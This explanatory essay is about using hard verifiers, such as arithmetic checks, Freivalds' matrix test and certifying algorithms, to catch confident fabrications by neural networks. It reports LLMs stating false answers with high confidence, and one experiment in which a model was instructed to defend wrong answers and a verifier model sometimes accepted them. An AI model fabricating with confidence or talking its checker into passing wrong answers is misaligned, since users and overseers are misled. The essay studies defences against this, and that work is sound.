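# Hard consistency checks around neural networks as a defence against confident fabrication

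## What is a confident fabrication, and what is a hard check?

A hard consistency check is a fixed rule that a computer system applies to a neural network's output before anyone relies on it. A neural network is a program with numerical parameters, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. Training makes most outputs plausible and many of them true, but the network can still produce a false output in the same form, and with the same apparent certainty, as a true one. A hard check can catch some of these false outputs. For example, software that matches points between two photographs can test whether a single rigid scene, seen from two camera positions, could have produced all the matches. Software that writes mathematical proofs can pass each proof to a program that applies the rules of logic line by line.

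Suppose a network, asked to factor 91, outputs 91 = 7 × 13. Multiplying 7 by 13 gives 91, so the claim is true regardless of how the network was designed or trained. If the network had output 91 = 7 × 23, the same multiplication would have given 161 and exposed the error. The requirement that the two factors multiply to the given number is an *invariant*, a relation that every correct output satisfies. The procedure that tests it is a *verifier*, and the part of the system whose behaviour comes from training is the *learned component*.

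### Fabrication

A *fabrication* is an output presented as fact but unsupported by the input or the world. For language models, the usual word is "hallucination". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "confabulation", which its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The definition also covers outputs that diverge from the prompt or contradict the model's earlier statements. Some commenters told NIST that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both ascribe human traits to software. The objection is fair, and "fabrication" should not imply intent here.

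The facts used to judge a claim are a matter of choice. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence, to its present loose sense of any fluent falsehood. They imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. That answer is wrong if graded on faithfulness to the passage but right if graded on general knowledge. Liu and colleagues therefore want every evaluation to name its reference world, meaning the document, database or body of fact that determines whether a claim is true, false or unknown. A verifier also needs a reference world, in a form that a program can apply, and arithmetic supplies one that nobody disputes.

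Language models sometimes fabricate arithmetic. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked two OpenAI models about 500 prime numbers. One of them, GPT-4, answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is actually 9685. Asked in a separate conversation whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no, so a missing fact cannot explain the error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model commits to an answer with its first word and then produces a justification to fit it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer systems also invent answers. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, they got three different expansions, all wrong.

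Language models learn to predict text during pretraining, and this stage produces falsehoods even when the data contains no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an idealised case, the rate of these falsehoods is at least roughly the share of facts that occur only once in the data. In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues argue that later training does not remove the falsehoods because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

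### Why stated confidence is not independent evidence

A network's confidence in an answer comes from the same parameters that produced the answer, so it is not an independent check. This applies to the probability an image classifier attaches to each label and the probability a language model attaches to each word. It also applies when a language model writes "95% sure" on request. As *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) puts it, when a model is asked for its confidence, "the answer is more text".

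Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how three models, chiefly Google's Gemma 3 27B, produce confidence ratings. The network assesses its answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the assessment at the position just after it, and expresses it in words when prompted for a rating. The researchers copied the stored values from a question on which Gemma had reported low confidence into one on which it had reported high confidence. The reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

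Other experiments change a model's stated confidence in other ways. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions with a candidate answer placed in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. Confidence in the same answer was on average 16 to 27 points higher, on a scale of 100, when it appeared in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) identified a compact group of internal components in two small models that raise stated confidence on wrong answers. Altering the activity of those components after the model had answered brought its stated confidence much closer to its actual success rate.

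Confidence is still somewhat informative. Gemma rated a right answer above a wrong one about 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But a network's answer and its confidence rating come from the same parameters, so a defect that leads it to output 7 × 23 can also lead it to report 99% certainty in that answer. Multiplying the factors doesn't use those parameters, so the check can't inherit their defects.

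### Propose, check, accept or abstain

A system built around a hard check runs through the following steps.

1. The learned component receives an input and proposes an output, in a form that the verifier can test. The bare statement "91 is not prime" gives multiplication nothing to work on, so the system asks for the factors.
2. The verifier tests the proposal against the invariants. It takes no account of the network's confidence.
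3. If every invariant holds, the system accepts the output and releases it.
4. If any invariant fails, the system rejects the output. It may then ask the learned component for another proposal, usually up to some limit.
5. If no proposal passes, the system *abstains*: it returns no answer.

Given 91, a network might first propose 7 × 23, which the verifier rejects, and then 7 × 13, which it accepts. For 97, which is prime, no pair of factors greater than 1 will pass, so the system abstains. That outcome is correct, but it does not prove that 97 is prime, because the system would also abstain on a composite number if the network failed to find its factors.

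The division of labour works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, factoring a large number may take enormous effort, but checking two proposed factors takes only one multiplication. The network can use any shortcut or rule of thumb it learned in training, because rejecting a bad proposal takes little time.

The check is *hard* because its rejection is final, however confident the network is. A softer design might turn the check's result into a score, add it to the network's confidence, and release the output if the total is high enough. That design could release 7 × 23 despite the failed arithmetic check if the network were 99% confident in it.

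Networks can also learn to abstain without a verifier. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is avoidable because a model can decline to answer when uncertain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. A network trained this way abstains based on its own estimate of its uncertainty, whereas a hard check triggers abstention when an invariant is broken.

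### Sound and complete

A verifier is *sound* if it accepts no wrong output, and *complete* if it rejects no correct one. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) writes soundness as a condition on a verifier *v* that returns 1 or 0 for a problem *x* and a proposed output *y*: if *v*(*x*, *y*) = 1, then *y* is a correct output for *x*. Completeness is the converse: if *y* is correct, then *v*(*x*, *y*) = 1.

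Full multiplication is both complete and sound, but a check that compares only the last digit is complete without being sound. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors, so for 7 × 13 the verifier computes 7 × 3 = 21 and accepts because 21 and 91 both end in 1. Every correct factorisation of 91 passes this test, but so does 7 × 23, which equals 161. With 7 as one factor, one in ten candidates for the other passes: 3, 13, 23, 33 and so on.

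| Check on a claimed factorisation of 91 | 7 × 13 | 7 × 23 | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply in full | accepts | rejects | yes | yes |
| Multiply the last digits only | accepts | accepts | no | yes |
| Look the pair up in a times table that stops at 12 × 12 | rejects | rejects | yes | no |

Every correct output satisfies an invariant, so a verifier that rejects only outputs that break an invariant is complete, at least when it can test the invariant exactly. Soundness is harder, because the invariants must together exclude every wrong output. *Incomplete invariants* are those that some wrong outputs also satisfy. The last-digit rule would have caught GPT-4's claim about 9677, because 13 × 745 must end in 5. It would have missed a claim in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), where a model factors 10463 as 103 × 101, because the true product, 10403, also ends in 3.

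Programmers use both kinds of verifier daily. A unit test runs a program on a few chosen inputs and compares the results with known answers, so an incorrect program will pass if it handles those inputs correctly. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, requires a proof that covers every input the specification allows. Wilf and colleagues call it sound but not complete, meaning that any program Verus accepts meets its specification, but Verus can reject a correct program.

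Bayes' rule puts a figure on what an acceptance is worth as evidence. It multiplies the odds that the output is correct by

P(accept | correct) / P(accept | wrong).

A complete check makes the numerator 1. If a network's wrong second factors ended in each of the ten digits equally often, the last-digit check would have a denominator of about 1/10, and an acceptance would raise the odds that the answer is right about tenfold. This assumption favours the check, since fabrications tend to resemble right answers, as 103 × 101 does. Full multiplication makes the denominator zero, so an accepted answer is certain to be right, however unreliable the network is.

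Soundness holds only relative to a *specification*, the formal statement of what counts as correct. If the specification reads "two whole numbers whose product is 91", the verifier must accept 1 × 91, which is true and of no use to someone who wanted to know whether 91 is prime. Nor does it cover claims that the network never made. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, points out that substituting a candidate into an equation can confirm the candidate but cannot show that the list of solutions has no gaps. (Yin calls this a lack of completeness, which is a different use of the word.)

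The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an acceptance to mean anything: the verifier's code, the data it reads and the specification. For the factorisation, that means the multiplication routine, the machine that runs it and the number 91. If a copying error turns 91 into 161, a faultless verifier will accept 7 × 23. The main attraction of this arrangement is that the network stays outside the trusted base, so anyone can audit a few lines of arithmetic instead of having to trust billions of parameters that nobody can audit.

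Verification that uses a hard check can still depend on a learned component. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a proof checker, to check a language model's solutions to research conjectures. Lean's acceptance guaranteed the formal statements. To establish that those statements matched the conjectures as mathematicians had posed them, the team had a language model translate each statement back into English for comparison. A mistranslation could leave the team with a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

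### Judges, thresholds and conformal prediction

Many systems ask a second network whether the first network's output is right. This resembles a check, but the judge is also a learned component, and its errors tend to fall on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this overlap is larger between models that are individually accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate that *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Their ten judges had a correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, each more than 90% accurate, made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A judge shown 91 = 7 × 23 would very probably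 reject it, but neither a single judge nor a vote among several is guaranteed to do so.

A confidence threshold releases an output only when the network's confidence exceeds a set value. The rule is fixed, as in a hard check, but the confidence it tests comes from the network. Choosing a more accurate network may not help. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading language models and found that the most accurate was not the one whose stated confidence best matched its results. Kalai and colleagues (2026) put the threshold in the question by telling four leading models how wrong answers and abstentions would be scored. When the scoring made answering worthwhile only above 75% or 90% certainty, all four scored worse than they would have by never answering.

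Thresholds can still be useful for sorting. The model that Khaitan and colleagues studied forecast its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures before attempting it. Its forecasts averaged 62%, but it settled only nine conjectures, or 10%. A threshold of 80% would have selected nine conjectures, three of which the model settled. That 33% success rate is much higher than the rate for the whole list, though still far below 80%.

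Conformal prediction offers a different kind of mathematical guarantee. It turns a network's scores into a set of possible answers. An engineer collects, say, 999 questions with known answers and records for each a number that measures how badly the known answer fits the network's output. She then finds the 900th smallest number. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer whose number is no larger than that value. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, in no special order, its true answer's number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the set contains the true answer with a probability of at least 90%.

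That figure is an average over many similar questions. The set returned for 91 could contain only the wrong answer 7 × 23, as long as such misses stay within one question in ten overall. The figure also no longer holds if the new questions differ in kind from the old ones. Multiplying the factors checks a single claim, and the result does not depend on earlier questions. However, conformal prediction needs only examples with known answers, not an invariant, so it can be used for questions such as whether a photograph of a mole shows a melanoma, where no rule comparable to multiplication separates right answers from wrong ones.

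## What must hold before a check gives a guarantee?

A hard check gives a guarantee when its verifier is sound. For an input *x*, let *C*(*x*) be the set of correct outputs and *A*(*x*) the set of outputs that the verifier accepts. The verifier is sound if *A*(*x*) is a subset of *C*(*x*) for every *x*. If the task is to split 91 into two factors greater than 1, *C*(91) contains only 7 × 13 and 13 × 7. Full multiplication accepts exactly those two. The last-digit check also accepts 7 × 23, which is 161, so its *A*(91) is not a subset of *C*(91).

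Accepted outputs are never wrong, whatever their source, exactly when *A*(*x*) lies inside *C*(*x*), written *A*(*x*) ⊆ *C*(*x*). The system releases only members of *A*(*x*), so if all of them are correct, every released output is correct. This holds whether the proposals come from a well-trained network, a badly trained one or a random number generator. Conversely, if *A*(*x*) contains even one wrong output, some source would propose it and the system would release it.

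Containment is a property of the verifier alone. A guarantee for one particular network would require only the weaker condition that it never proposes anything in the part of *A*(*x*) outside *C*(*x*). But nobody can establish that by inspecting billions of parameters, a good record on past inputs does not establish it for the next one, and it may no longer hold after the network is retrained.

### Invariants, facts and code

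A running verifier is a program that applies a rule to some facts, and a flaw in any of the three can let wrong outputs into *A*(*x*). Suppose a program should sort the list 3, 1, 2 but returns 1, 2, 4. A verifier that tests only whether the output is in increasing order will accept it. The verifier must also test whether the output has the same elements as the input. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls leaving out this second test a common pitfall.

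That extra test needs the original list, which the sorting program may be able to change. If the program overwrites the stored 3 with a 4, then 1, 2, 4 matches the altered list and passes. McConnell and colleagues therefore have the checker keep a copy that the program cannot reach, or monitor every change to the input. The checker's code can also have a bug. If it compared only the first two elements, it would accept 1, 2, 4 even with the right rule and an unaltered input.

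In symbols, let *I*(*x*) be the set of outputs that satisfy the invariants for *x*, and let *x*′ be the record of the input that the verifier actually reads. The guarantee *A*(*x*) ⊆ *C*(*x*) follows from three conditions:

1. The invariants exclude every wrong output, so that *I*(*x*) ⊆ *C*(*x*).
2. The facts are right, so that *x*′ = *x*. In practice, this means that they must not come from the component under test.
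3. The code does what it should, which is to accept only members of *I*(*x*′).

The condition on facts is easy to break with language models. If a system asks a model for a quotation and then asks the same model for the text of the document to compare them, a single defect can make both wrong in the same way, and they will agree. Fetching the document from an archive removes this common cause, but the archive may be wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that checking a retrieved source does not show that the source is correct.

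A verifier can be sound without being useful. If it rejects everything, its *A*(*x*) is empty and so lies inside any set. The times table that stops at 12 × 12 is like this for 91, since it rejects every proposed pair of factors. A useful verifier must accept enough correct outputs for the network to find one, unless the user can do without an answer. If each proposal from a network independently has a one in ten chance of giving the right factors, the chance that at least one of 20 proposals is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. How much abstention is tolerable depends on the use. A mathematician who gets no proof of a conjecture is no worse off than before, but a car that gets no estimate of its position at motorway speed needs something else to steer by.

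### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

The clearest example of a cheap check with a strong guarantee concerns matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Suppose an unreliable source receives two *n* × *n* matrices *M* and *N* and returns a third, *K*, which it claims is their product *MN*. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper test:

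1. The source commits to *K*.
2. The verifier draws a random vector *r*, a column of *n* numbers, tossing a fair coin to make each one 0 or 1.
3. It computes *Nr*, multiplies the result by *M* to get *M*(*Nr*), and separately computes *Kr*.
4. It accepts *K* if *M*(*Nr*) and *Kr* are equal.

A correct *K* always passes, so the test is complete. Each draw takes about 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 10,000, that is 300 million, compared with a trillion for the full product.

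For a small example, let *M* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *N* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the source returns 52 in place of 50. Four vectors are possible, and two of them expose the error:

| *r* | *M*(*Nr*) | *Kr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 52) | fails |
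| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 95) | fails |

In general, let *D* = *MN* − *K*, so that *K* passes only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. If *K* is wrong, *D* has a non-zero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. The *i*th entry of *Dr* is *d* × *r*ⱼ plus terms that depend on the other coins. Suppose we toss coin *j* last. The other terms are already fixed, and the two possible results of the last toss give totals that differ by *d*, so at most one of the totals is zero. A wrong *K* therefore passes with a probability of at most 1/2, and it passes 20 independent draws with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

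Random spot checks do much worse than Freivalds' test. With the computation needed for one draw at *n* = 10,000, the verifier could recompute 30,000 of the 100 million entries, which would find a single wrong entry with a probability of 0.03%. Freivalds' test adds up a random selection of the entries in every row, so each draw has at least a 50% chance of detecting an error, wherever it is.

Drawing from more than two numbers strengthens the test. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking language-model computations delegated to another machine, gives the bound for a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which division works. A wrong product passes one draw with a probability of at most one divided by the number of elements, so in a field with more than a billion elements, a single draw brings the error below one in a billion. *Maverick* also notes that when the claimed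 result is a matrix times a single vector, the test takes about as much computation as redoing the multiplication. The proof also needs exact arithmetic. On a machine that rounds, *M*(*Nr*) and *Kr* can differ slightly even when *K* is right, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding also lets through small errors in *K*.

The verifier must draw *r* after the answer is fixed. A source that knows *r* in advance can add any non-zero error *D* for which *Dr* = 0 to the true product and pass every time. Using 20 vectors doesn't help if the source knows them in advance and the matrices have more than 20 columns, because 20 linear equations in more than 20 unknowns always have a non-zero solution. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a protected module that sends matrix multiplications to an untrusted graphics processor. The module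 ties the two input matrices to its own authoritative records and freezes the claimed product before drawing its secret random vectors. It then uses only the frozen copy that passed. The records matter as much as the secrecy because the test checks *K* against whatever *M* and *N* the verifier holds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) observes that an outside auditor running the test on a language model needs access to the model's weights or some other proof. A cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, is not enough by itself.

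Because the verifier makes random draws, *A*(*x*) changes from run to run and can occasionally contain a wrong *K*. The check guarantees that, for any two matrices and any wrong product, the chance of this is below one in a million after 20 draws. That probability comes from the verifier's own draws, so it does not depend on a sample of old questions, as the figure from conformal prediction does. The guarantee holds even against someone who knows the test and picks the worst possible error.

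Random choice can also repair a weak invariant. McConnell and colleagues discuss casting out nines, which checks a multiplication by replacing each number with its remainder on division by 9. The false claim 7 × 13 = 19 passes, because the correct answer, 91, differs from 19 by 72, a multiple of 9. Suppose the verifier instead draws its divisor at random from the 25 primes below 100, after the source has committed to 19. Only 2 and 3 divide 72, so the other 23 primes expose the error. For larger numbers, McConnell and colleagues prove that a large enough pool of primes makes the chance of a miss as small as the user likes, because no number has many different prime factors.

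All these bounds assume that the verifier calculates correctly. Zhang and colleagues consider a person who sometimes makes mistakes while checking a language model's claim. If a wrong claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most *q*, and the person executes each check correctly with probability at least *c*, then the wrong claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). For Freivalds' test and a person who is right 90% of the time, this bound is 0.55 instead of 0.5, so getting the chance of accepting a wrong product below 5% takes six passed checks instead of five. But the person can also reject a correct product by mistake in any check, and after six checks the guaranteed probability of accepting one is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. Weaker checks must be repeated many more times. For a conference schedule with 100 requirements, where the reviewer checks one at random each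 time, Zhang and colleagues calculate that reaching the same 5% limit would take more than 300 passed checks.

### Program checking and certifying algorithms

Computer scientists have tried to extend this kind of check well beyond matrices. In *program checking*, the theory Blum and Kannan (1995) developed in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, a checker tests a program's answer on one input and may run the program on other inputs to do so. With high probability, the checker must accept if the program is right on every input and reject if the program's answer on the given input is wrong. If that answer is right but the program errs elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject, so the definition weakens completeness to preserve soundness.

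One of their examples is graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a program outputs that graphs *G* and *H* are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of them, scrambles its labels, and runs the program to test whether the result is isomorphic to *G*. If the original output is true, a correct program will return yes for every scrambled *G* and no for every scrambled *H*. If it is false, a scrambled *G* and a scrambled *H* are indistinguishable, so the program's result matches the coin only half the time. Twenty rounds again bring the chance of accepting a false output below one in a million. The checker uses the program's results without assuming that any of them is true.

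A *certifying algorithm* makes its answers easier to check by returning each one with a *witness*, which is extra information that proves the answer correct for that input. McConnell and colleagues require that a simple program can test the witness and that a user can easily understand why a valid witness means the answer is correct.

The greatest common divisor of 91 and 35 is 7. Division confirms that 7 goes into both numbers, but so does 1, so this isn't enough to prove that 7 is the greatest. The witness (2, −5) completes the proof, because 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. Any number that divides both 91 and 35 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 7, so no common divisor can be larger than 7. The user does not need to know how the algorithm found 2 and −5 or why such a pair always exists.

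The approach grew out of a bug in LEDA, a widely used software library. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that decided whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. The algorithm was well known to be correct. Two years later a researcher sent the library's developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. They took some days to find the programming error, and then decided that a program should justify its answers in a form that users can easily check. The new version returned a description of a drawing for a planar graph, and for a non-planar one it pointed out a forbidden pattern that every non-planar graph contains. The planarity module has about 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. For a related problem, finding the largest set of links that share no endpoint, the figures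 are 280 and 26.

Checking a yes-or-no answer requires some extra information, called a witness. McConnell and colleagues observe that if a deterministic checker could quickly confirm a bare yes or no, one could solve the original problem just as quickly by running the checker on both answers and keeping the one it accepted. They also prove that every deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can be made certifying, at least in a weak sense, by using that proof as part of the witness. Nobody has such a proof for a large neural network, so its witnesses have to come from the structure of the problem.

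The network can supply the witness itself, because no witness, even a forged one, can make a sound checker accept a false answer. McConnell and colleagues similarly argue that if the checker accepts, the result is correct even if someone has tampered with the program. Acceptance covers only that one input, and the program may still fail on another. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies the idea to tools that analyse other software, a field that now has standard witness formats.

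### What a verifier adds to a generator

These results concern one question at a time, whereas a system that produces new mathematics faces an open-ended task. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves what a perfect verifier can and cannot contribute to that task. In its model, some statements are valid, and some of the valid ones are also valuable. A generator sees a growing list of valuable statements, which represents the mathematical literature, and produces new statements. An invalid output is a hallucination, and a valid but worthless one is a triviality. One example of a triviality in the paper is a computer-verified formula that combines the golden ratio, Euler's identity and the Riemann zeta function, but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

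One crude way to use a verifier is to go through all possible statements and output each one that passes and is not already on the list. This method eventually covers every valuable statement and never produces a falsehood, but if there are infinitely many worthless truths, it produces infinitely many of them too.

In some settings, no method without a verifier can avoid both hallucinating and missing valuable statements. Li and colleagues construct an infinite series of possible worlds, each with more valuable truths than the one before, and a final world that contains them all. Any finite list of examples fits both the final world and one of the smaller ones. If the generator outputs statements that are valuable in the final world but invalid in the smaller one, it hallucinates in the smaller world, and if it withholds them, it misses valuable statements in the final one. More examples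 don't solve the problem, because an opponent who chooses their order can recreate it with a larger world from the series. A verifier solves it by showing which statements are valid.

The verifier accepts both valuable and trivial statements, so it does not help tell them apart. Li and colleagues prove that when the set of valid statements is already known, a verifier does not help a generator to output all the unseen valuable statements and nothing else. They also calculate how much avoiding trivialities reduces coverage in one family of cases, where the literature contains a share α of the valuable statements. A generator that produces only finitely many trivialities can be guaranteed to cover at most α/2 of the valuable statements. If the number of trivialities may grow without limit, guaranteed coverage rises to 1 − α/2. With α = 1/3, that is a rise from one sixth to five sixths. The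 generator must keep producing trivialities indefinitely to reach the higher coverage, but they can be rare, with no more than about 1,000 in the first million outputs.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The verifier is perfect and gives a verdict on any string. A real proof checker fits that description only if each string includes its proof, because no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists. The generator has a list of the possible worlds from the start, and it can be any mathematical function, including one that no computer could run. Valuable outputs are defined only as members of an unknown set that the examples partly reveal. The results hold in the limit, with no bound on how long coverage takes. The impossibility result concerns specially constructed settings, so it does not show that every system without a verifier must hallucinate.

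### Questions without a sound verifier

Most questions people ask neural networks are unlike matrix products, and a critic could fairly say that guarantees of this kind are available mainly where they are least needed. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgements from their guarantees because these have no usable truth condition. In the terms used above, there is no agreed *C*(*x*) that could contain *A*(*x*). Other questions, such as what two people said in an unrecorded conversation, have a definite answer but no available evidence.

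A check that misses many errors can still give a partial guarantee, because any output that breaks an invariant is certainly wrong. For example, if the daily doses in a treatment plan do not add up to the stated weekly total, the plan contains a mistake. If they do add up, the arithmetic is right, but the drug may still be wrong for the patient. The guarantee covers only the part of the output that the verifier tested.

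For other checks, acceptance is only evidence, and someone has to measure how strong it is. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers and had no fixed checks to run. On 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones without any change, so acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. The researchers also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 6% of them, and 9% when Sonnet's instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing. These rates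 cover only two sets of instructions, and other ways of arguing for wrong answers might succeed more often.

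## How many false measurements can a consistency check tolerate?

Some networks output long lists of measurements that often can't be checked one at a time. Suppose a robot needs the position of the car ahead. A network marks the car's wheels and headlights in a camera image, and a separate program, the solver, computes the position from the marked points. If the network marks a wheel where there is none, the error can't be detected from that point alone. But the correct points must all fit a single rigid car, so the solver can search for the position that fits most of the points. *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (Carlone, 2022) works out when an answer found this way must be close to the truth.

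An *inlier* is a measurement that fits the true model within the noise, and an *outlier* is one that does not. A fabricated measurement is an outlier unless it happens to fit the true model. The solver has no labels marking which measurements are inliers and which are outliers.

### The mean, the median and the breakdown point

The simplest case has a single unknown number. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a wall from five images and outputs 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60 metres. The mean is 20 and the median is 10. If the last output were 6,000 instead of 60, the mean would rise to 1,208, but the median would still be 10.

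The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the smallest share of the measurements that an opponent must alter to move the estimate as far as they like. Altering one of *n* measurements is enough to move the mean that far, so its breakdown point is 1/*n*. To move the median of five measurements that far, the opponent must alter three, and for large *n* the median's breakdown point is about one half. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, trace the concept to Frank Hampel's 1968 dissertation.

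Half is also the limit for any estimator that is *equivariant*, meaning that adding a constant to every measurement adds the same constant to the estimate. Suppose the original readings are 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and an opponent adds a large number λ to the last three. An opponent could produce the same list by starting with all six readings higher by λ and subtracting λ from the first three. If altering three readings could never move the estimate by more than some distance *K*, the estimate for this list would be within *K* of both the estimate for the six low readings and the estimate for the six high ones. Those two estimates differ by λ, so this is impossible when λ is more than 2*K*.

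An estimator that always returns 10 metres never breaks down, but it is not equivariant and is useless. Davies and Gather mention a better reason to give up equivariance, which is prior knowledge of the range of possible values. If the room is 20 metres long, a program can discard any distance above 20, and no number of false readings can push the estimate beyond that. Agreement among the readings cannot replace this outside knowledge of the room.

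Lines are harder to protect than single numbers because an opponent can change a point's horizontal position as well as its height. *Robustness of the deepest projection regression functional* (Zuo, 2018) gives a breakdown point of 0% in large samples for least squares, the standard way to fit a line. Least absolute deviations reduces to the median when there is only one unknown number, but for a line its breakdown point is also 0%, because a single point placed far enough to one side can swing the whole line. Other estimators, such as least median of squares, reach 50%.

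### Four estimators

Let *x* be the model, such as a distance, a line or the position of a car. Let *y*ᵢ be measurement number *i* and *f*ᵢ(*x*) the value the model predicts for it. The *residual* *r*ᵢ(*x*) = ‖*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ(*x*)‖ is the size of the difference between the two. Carlone compares four estimators built from residuals. In the formulas below, ωᵢ is 1 if the estimator keeps measurement *i* and 0 if it discards it, *m* is the number of measurements to keep, and *c* is a tolerance.

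| Estimator | Formula | Answer for 9, 10, 10, 11, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | minimise Σ *r*ᵢ(*x*)² | 20 |
| Least trimmed squares | minimise Σ ωᵢ *r*ᵢ(*x*)², where Σ ωᵢ = *m* | 10, if *m* = 4 |
| Maximum consensus | maximise Σ ωᵢ, where ωᵢ *r*ᵢ(*x*)² ≤ *c*² for every *i* | anything from 9 to 11, if *c* = 2 |
| Truncated least squares | minimise Σ min(*r*ᵢ(*x*)², *c*²) | 10, if *c* = 2 |

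Least squares gives the mean here, and squaring the residuals gives the 60 a lot of weight. Least trimmed squares needs the number of inliers in advance, which someone using a network's output rarely knows. Maximum consensus and truncated least squares need only the tolerance. Truncated least squares caps each squared residual at *c*², so moving an outlier from 60 to 6,000 doesn't increase its contribution to the sum.

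Maximum consensus counts the measurements within the tolerance and ignores how well they fit, so every answer from 9 to 11 ties. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation*, note that maximum consensus is also sensitive to the choice of tolerance. In an extreme case where *c* is 26 metres, any answer from 34 to 35 is within the tolerance of all five readings, so maximum consensus ranks it above 10. Truncated least squares still returns 10, because its loss there is 678, compared with at least 2,982 for answers from 34 to 35.

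Engineers usually derive the tolerance from the expected noise. Carlone sets it so that noise would push only one in 10,000 true measurements outside it. A tolerance this wide may also accept slightly more false measurements than a tighter one would.

### A contract for maximum consensus

An *estimation contract* is a set of conditions on the measurements under which an estimator must return an answer near the truth. Carlone's contracts put conditions only on the inliers, so the outliers can be anything, including values chosen by an opponent who has seen the inliers.

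Let *d* be the smallest number of measurements that can determine the model, such as two points for a line or three for a plane. A set of measurements is *degenerate* if several models fit it equally well. For example, two points at the same spot are degenerate because any line through that spot fits both. In the simplest case of Carlone's contract for maximum consensus, the inliers contain no noise and the tolerance is zero. Maximum consensus then returns the true model exactly if at least (*n* + *d*)/2 of the *n* measurements are inliers and no set of *d* inliers is degenerate.

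The proof counts measurements. The *consensus set* of a model is the set of measurements that agree with it within the tolerance.

1. The true model fits every inlier, so its consensus set has at least (*n* + *d*)/2 members.
2. Maximum consensus returns a model with the largest possible consensus set, so the returned model also has at least (*n* + *d*)/2 members in its set.
3. The number of inliers plus the number of measurements in the returned set is therefore at least *n* + *d*. Only *n* measurements exist, so at least *d* inliers must be in the returned set.
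4. The true model and the returned model both fit those *d* inliers exactly. The inliers are not degenerate, so only one model can fit them, and the two models are the same.

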